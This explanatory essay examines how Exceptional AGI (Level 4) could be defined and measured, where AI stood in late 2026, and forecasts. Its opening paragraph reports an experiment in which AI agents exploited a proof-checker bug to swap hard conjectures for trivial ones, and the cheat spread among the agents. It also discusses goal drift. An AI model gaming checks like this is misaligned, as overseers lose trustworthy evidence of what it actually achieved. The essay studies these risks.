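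Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues that shows how such a group can go wrong. AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One of them discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Other agents learned the trick and copied it, while some warned their peers, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating with the power to punish the cheats or call in the experimenters.

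### Is it still reasonable to defer goal drift?

Goal drift could happen if a system learned so much during use that it changed the concepts used to define its goals. Suppose developers train an AI to respect patients' wishes. After months of reading psychology, it might come to see a person as a bundle of conflicting impulses, and it would then have to decide which of them counted as wishes. Its earlier training might no longer determine how it behaved.

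The plan does cover a similar-looking problem called goal misgeneralisation. If the cheapest flight was always first on the list during training, an assistant may have learned to pick the first flight, and the mistake will appear when a website sorts its list differently. The mistake happens because the developers were wrong about the assistant's goal, not because the assistant has learned something new.

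Shah and colleagues gave several reasons to defer work on goal drift. Reasoning during use seemed far too weak to overturn a model's basic concepts. In 2020 Cotra had expected AI to lag well behind people for a long time at learning how to learn. The design that lets companies train current models quickly in parallel also limits how much step-by-step reasoning the models can do. Finally, Shah and colleagues cited ARC-AGI, a benchmark that tests the ability to learn from a few examples and that its creators meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. They cited the benchmark's purpose rather than any model's score, and that purpose is weak evidence about how long it would stay hard for AI.

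Mowshowitz suspected in 2025 that they were already wrong about the timing. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the clear limitations of current models. But they also note that models can now do much more when given useful material during use, through web searches, retrieved documents and tools. A system's behaviour can therefore change over a long project while its weights stay fixed. The cheating at the simulated conference spread from agent to agent during the task. That was probably a change of tactics and not of goals, but it happened after training had ended.

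Shah and colleagues want developers to keep monitoring how well AI systems learn to learn, to notice when goal drift becomes plausible. By that test, work on goal drift may need to start well before Exceptional AGI (Level 4). Genewein and colleagues expect even an AGI at the median human level, two levels lower, to keep learning from its experience. That would remove the main reason for deferring the work.

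## Could anyone tell that the level had been reached, and how close is AI to it?

Nobody could say for certain today whether a given AI system is an Exceptional AGI, because Level 4 specifies how well a system must perform but not on which tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledged this when they published the scale. They left open which tasks belong in the "wide range", how many of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, are required. They also declined to propose a benchmark, because the work would be immensely complex and they wanted other organisations and disciplines to take part.

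On the share, they gave two different answers. In the main text, a system that passes the majority of a future benchmark has, for practical purposes, reached the level. In a footnote they expect the figure to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose testers agree on ten tasks and one system gets these results:

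| Task | System's percentile among skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Writing software | 99.9 |
| Proving theorems | 99.9 |
| Translating Japanese contracts | 99.6 |
| Preparing tax returns | 99.5 |
| Reading chest X-rays | 99.3 |
| Drafting patents | 99.2 |
| Writing news reports | 99.1 |
| Planning a clinical trial | 99.0 |
| Learning an unfamiliar board game | 97 |
| Judging research proposals | 40 |

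If a system must pass 80% of the tasks to reach a level, this system is at Level 4. If it must pass 90%, it is at Level 3. If it must pass all ten, it is at Level 1, because it does worse than the median skilled adult at judging proposals. If learning a new skill is compulsory, it misses Level 4 however many of the other tasks it must pass.

The result also depends on how testers divide up the work. If they split software into eleven separate tasks, the same system passes 18 out of 20 and meets the 90% requirement for Level 4. Nobody would do that openly, but a benchmark made mostly of easily scored tasks could have much the same effect, since AI systems tend to be strongest on them. Morris and colleagues wanted tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score.

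They also left open whether the people in the comparison group may use tools, including AI. Their example is the self-driving car, which testers should probably compare with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. This choice could determine whether a system reaches Level 4. A system at the 99th percentile of unaided radiologists might rank far lower among radiologists with good diagnostic software. If the radiologists could consult the system itself, it could hardly beat them, because they could copy its answers, and its percentile would mostly reflect how often they wrongly overruled it.

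It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to show that it has. Morris and colleagues think it would be enough to find a few tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. They want testers to keep adding new tasks, so any finding that a system had reached a level would always be somewhat provisional.

### How many experts would the test need?

Even with an agreed list of tasks, the 99th percentile is hard to locate, because members of the top 1% are rare in any sample. If testers pick *n* skilled people at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the top 1% is

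0.99^*n*

A random sample of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1%. A system that outperformed all 100 radiologists in a test might therefore not have faced anyone in the top 1%. Testers need a sample of 299 to be 95% sure of including at least one such person.

By the same arithmetic, a system exactly at the 99th percentile would beat 299 randomly chosen radiologists in a row only about 5% of the time, so a system that did so would very probably be at Level 4 for that task. Beating 100 in a row only makes it unlikely that the system is below about the 97th percentile.

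Testers would have to repeat this for each task, so a benchmark of 100 tasks would need 29,900 expert sittings. The experts in highest demand would presumably be the least willing to take part, and some skills have fewer than 299 practitioners worldwide. The calculation also wrongly assumes that one sitting measures a person's or a system's ability exactly.

### Google DeepMind's framework for measurement

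Google DeepMind published a partial answer to these problems in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Morris, Dafoe and Legg, who worked on the Levels of AGI, co-wrote the paper.

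The proposal is to test a system on a range of tasks for each of ten faculties, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. This gives a separate result for each faculty instead of a single score. The test questions should stay unpublished, because a model that has seen the answers in training can do well without having the ability. An independent party should also check the tasks and the results.

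This addresses several of the questions from 2023. The faculties narrow down which tasks count. All ten matter because Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in any of them to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They also want people to have at least the same tools as the AI system.

But the percentiles do not translate directly into Level 4, which compares a system with skilled adults. The percentiles compare it with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). The two groups are nearly the same for attention, which every adult has, but very different for specialist knowledge, which the framework treats as part of memory. Suppose one person in 200 in the sample is a lawyer, and every lawyer knows more law than everyone else. A system at the 99th percentile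 for legal knowledge would then know less law than any of the lawyers.

Burnell and colleagues' scoring may also be less strict than the minimum rule in the Levels of AGI. They suggest that the simplest way to score a faculty is to combine the results from all its tasks, in which case an excellent memory for facts could hide a poor memory for events.

They would also want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions about a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. Such a system would match almost anyone in the sample, but no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability. They considered a stricter test, in which the system must equal the best person in the sample, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

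So far the framework is mostly a plan. The paper's profiles describe three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Metacognition and learning are the abilities named in the longer definition of Exceptional AGI.

It is also hard to decide what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues would test a model together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the set-up can matter on a test of how well a model explores and solves unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the surrounding software let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that also preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost less. Morris and colleagues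 rate potential, so the higher score would presumably count. A system's level could then rise because someone wrote better software around an unchanged model.

### Do these gaps matter for planning?

When the safety paper came out, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, objected that AGI was too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". According to Nolan, who quotes this remark, a Google spokesperson said that a strict definition "is not central to our argument" and that the safeguards can apply to more than one definition of AGI.

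Khlaaf is right about measurement, and the complaint applies to Level 4 too, although Level 4 is more precise than most definitions. But Google's reply holds for most of the plan. Anyone designing oversight for a very capable system needs to know that people will struggle to check its work, whether the system would pass 80% or 95% of some future benchmark. The reply is weaker on dates. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, but people could examine the same systems in that year and still disagree about whether any of them qualified.

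A different objection is that the Levels of AGI has only two settings for breadth. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call the scale a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees. They propose six grades, from G.0 for no ability in any domain to G.5 for every human cognitive task. They give AlphaGo a G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car a G.2. A system that can handle most human cognitive domains gets a G.4, which is roughly the breadth that Level 4 requires.

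This objection matters for planning, because a system can be dangerous without the breadth of Level 4. But Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels cover much of that risk separately. Finer grades also don't make measurement much easier. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 and the considerably more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same grade, G.3.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, scores definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a public dispute over whether AGI had arrived. The Levels of AGI get high marks for generality and for being explicit about autonomy. They get partial marks for how easily someone could turn them into a test, how precisely they specify the comparison group, and how stable they would be over time. The high mark for generality looks generous, because the paper's own rules give only a partial mark if people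 can choose the tasks when they apply the definition, and Morris and colleagues left the tasks open. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring and concedes that nobody has tested whether other raters would agree.

These defects matter most when money or law depends on whether AGI has been reached. Aguilera Briones reports that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, which OpenAI would declare and a panel of independent experts would verify. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. They have not explained why, but a contract that depends on AGI needs a better definition of it than a research agenda does. Aguilera Briones exempts safety research from the criticism because work on deception or oversight can go ahead without anyone deciding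 whether a system counts as AGI.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 at Level 1, which is now far out of date. In mathematics, the best systems have surpassed what percentiles of skilled adults can describe. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. In November 2026, AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof came through Anthropic's Claude, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

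AI has also improved quickly at learning unfamiliar tasks. On 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person tested. Shah and colleagues cited this series of tests when they deferred goal drift. But beating the median person is at most a Level 2 result, and it is little evidence of how the model would compare with the quickest human learners.

Models do much worse at judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Over 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done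 little better than guessing. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance.

If 77% is what a typical researcher would score, these models fall short of Level 2 at this task. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs that addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which researchers felt confident and gave clearly different scores, which makes human agreement higher than it would be on ordinary proposals. They also measured agreement with people, not which projects would have succeeded, so a system with better judgement than the researchers would be marked wrong where it disagreed with them.

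Even so, the weakness is probably real. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote from literature that stopped at 2025, with papers that scientists published in 2026. The models took up similar tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI, the AI proposals trailed the human ones most on expected success. The ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that the models were not generally spotting opportunities that people had missed.

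The best systems of late 2026 therefore exceed Level 4 at some tasks and probably miss Level 2 at others. If an Exceptional AGI has to pass "a very high percentage" of tasks, they probably don't qualify yet. Deciding what is worth doing is part of most senior professional work, so a weakness in judgement is likely to lower a system's results in many fields. If a bare majority of tasks is enough, it is much less clear whether they qualify.

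### Forecasts of nearby milestones

Three forecasts from 2026 concern milestones close to Level 4. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). In November, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* the same month.

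| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Compared with Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century | Less depth, more breadth |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% | Probably much easier |
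| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Harder |

The panel's dates are a poor guide to when AI will reach Level 4, because the panel's milestone covers every occupation. A system could outperform 99% of lawyers, programmers and accountants years before meeting that milestone if it still fell short in one occupation, perhaps psychotherapy.

Legg's odds are in line with his earlier forecast. Nolan reported in 2025 that Legg's median forecast for AGI had been 2028 for decades. The name "Minimal AGI" suggests a system that can do what people typically can, which fits Legg's older definition. Such a system might be two levels below an Exceptional AGI.

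The AI Futures Project's forecast is the easiest to apply to Exceptional AGI. A system that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would also meet the Level 4 standard, so anyone who accepts the forecast's odds of such a system before 2028 should think an Exceptional AGI at least as likely in that period.

Differences in definition explain only a little of the twenty-year gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's. The project's milestone requires more depth than the panel's and almost as much breadth, yet the project expects it far sooner. The two groups disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress, and the project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its members might give earlier dates now.
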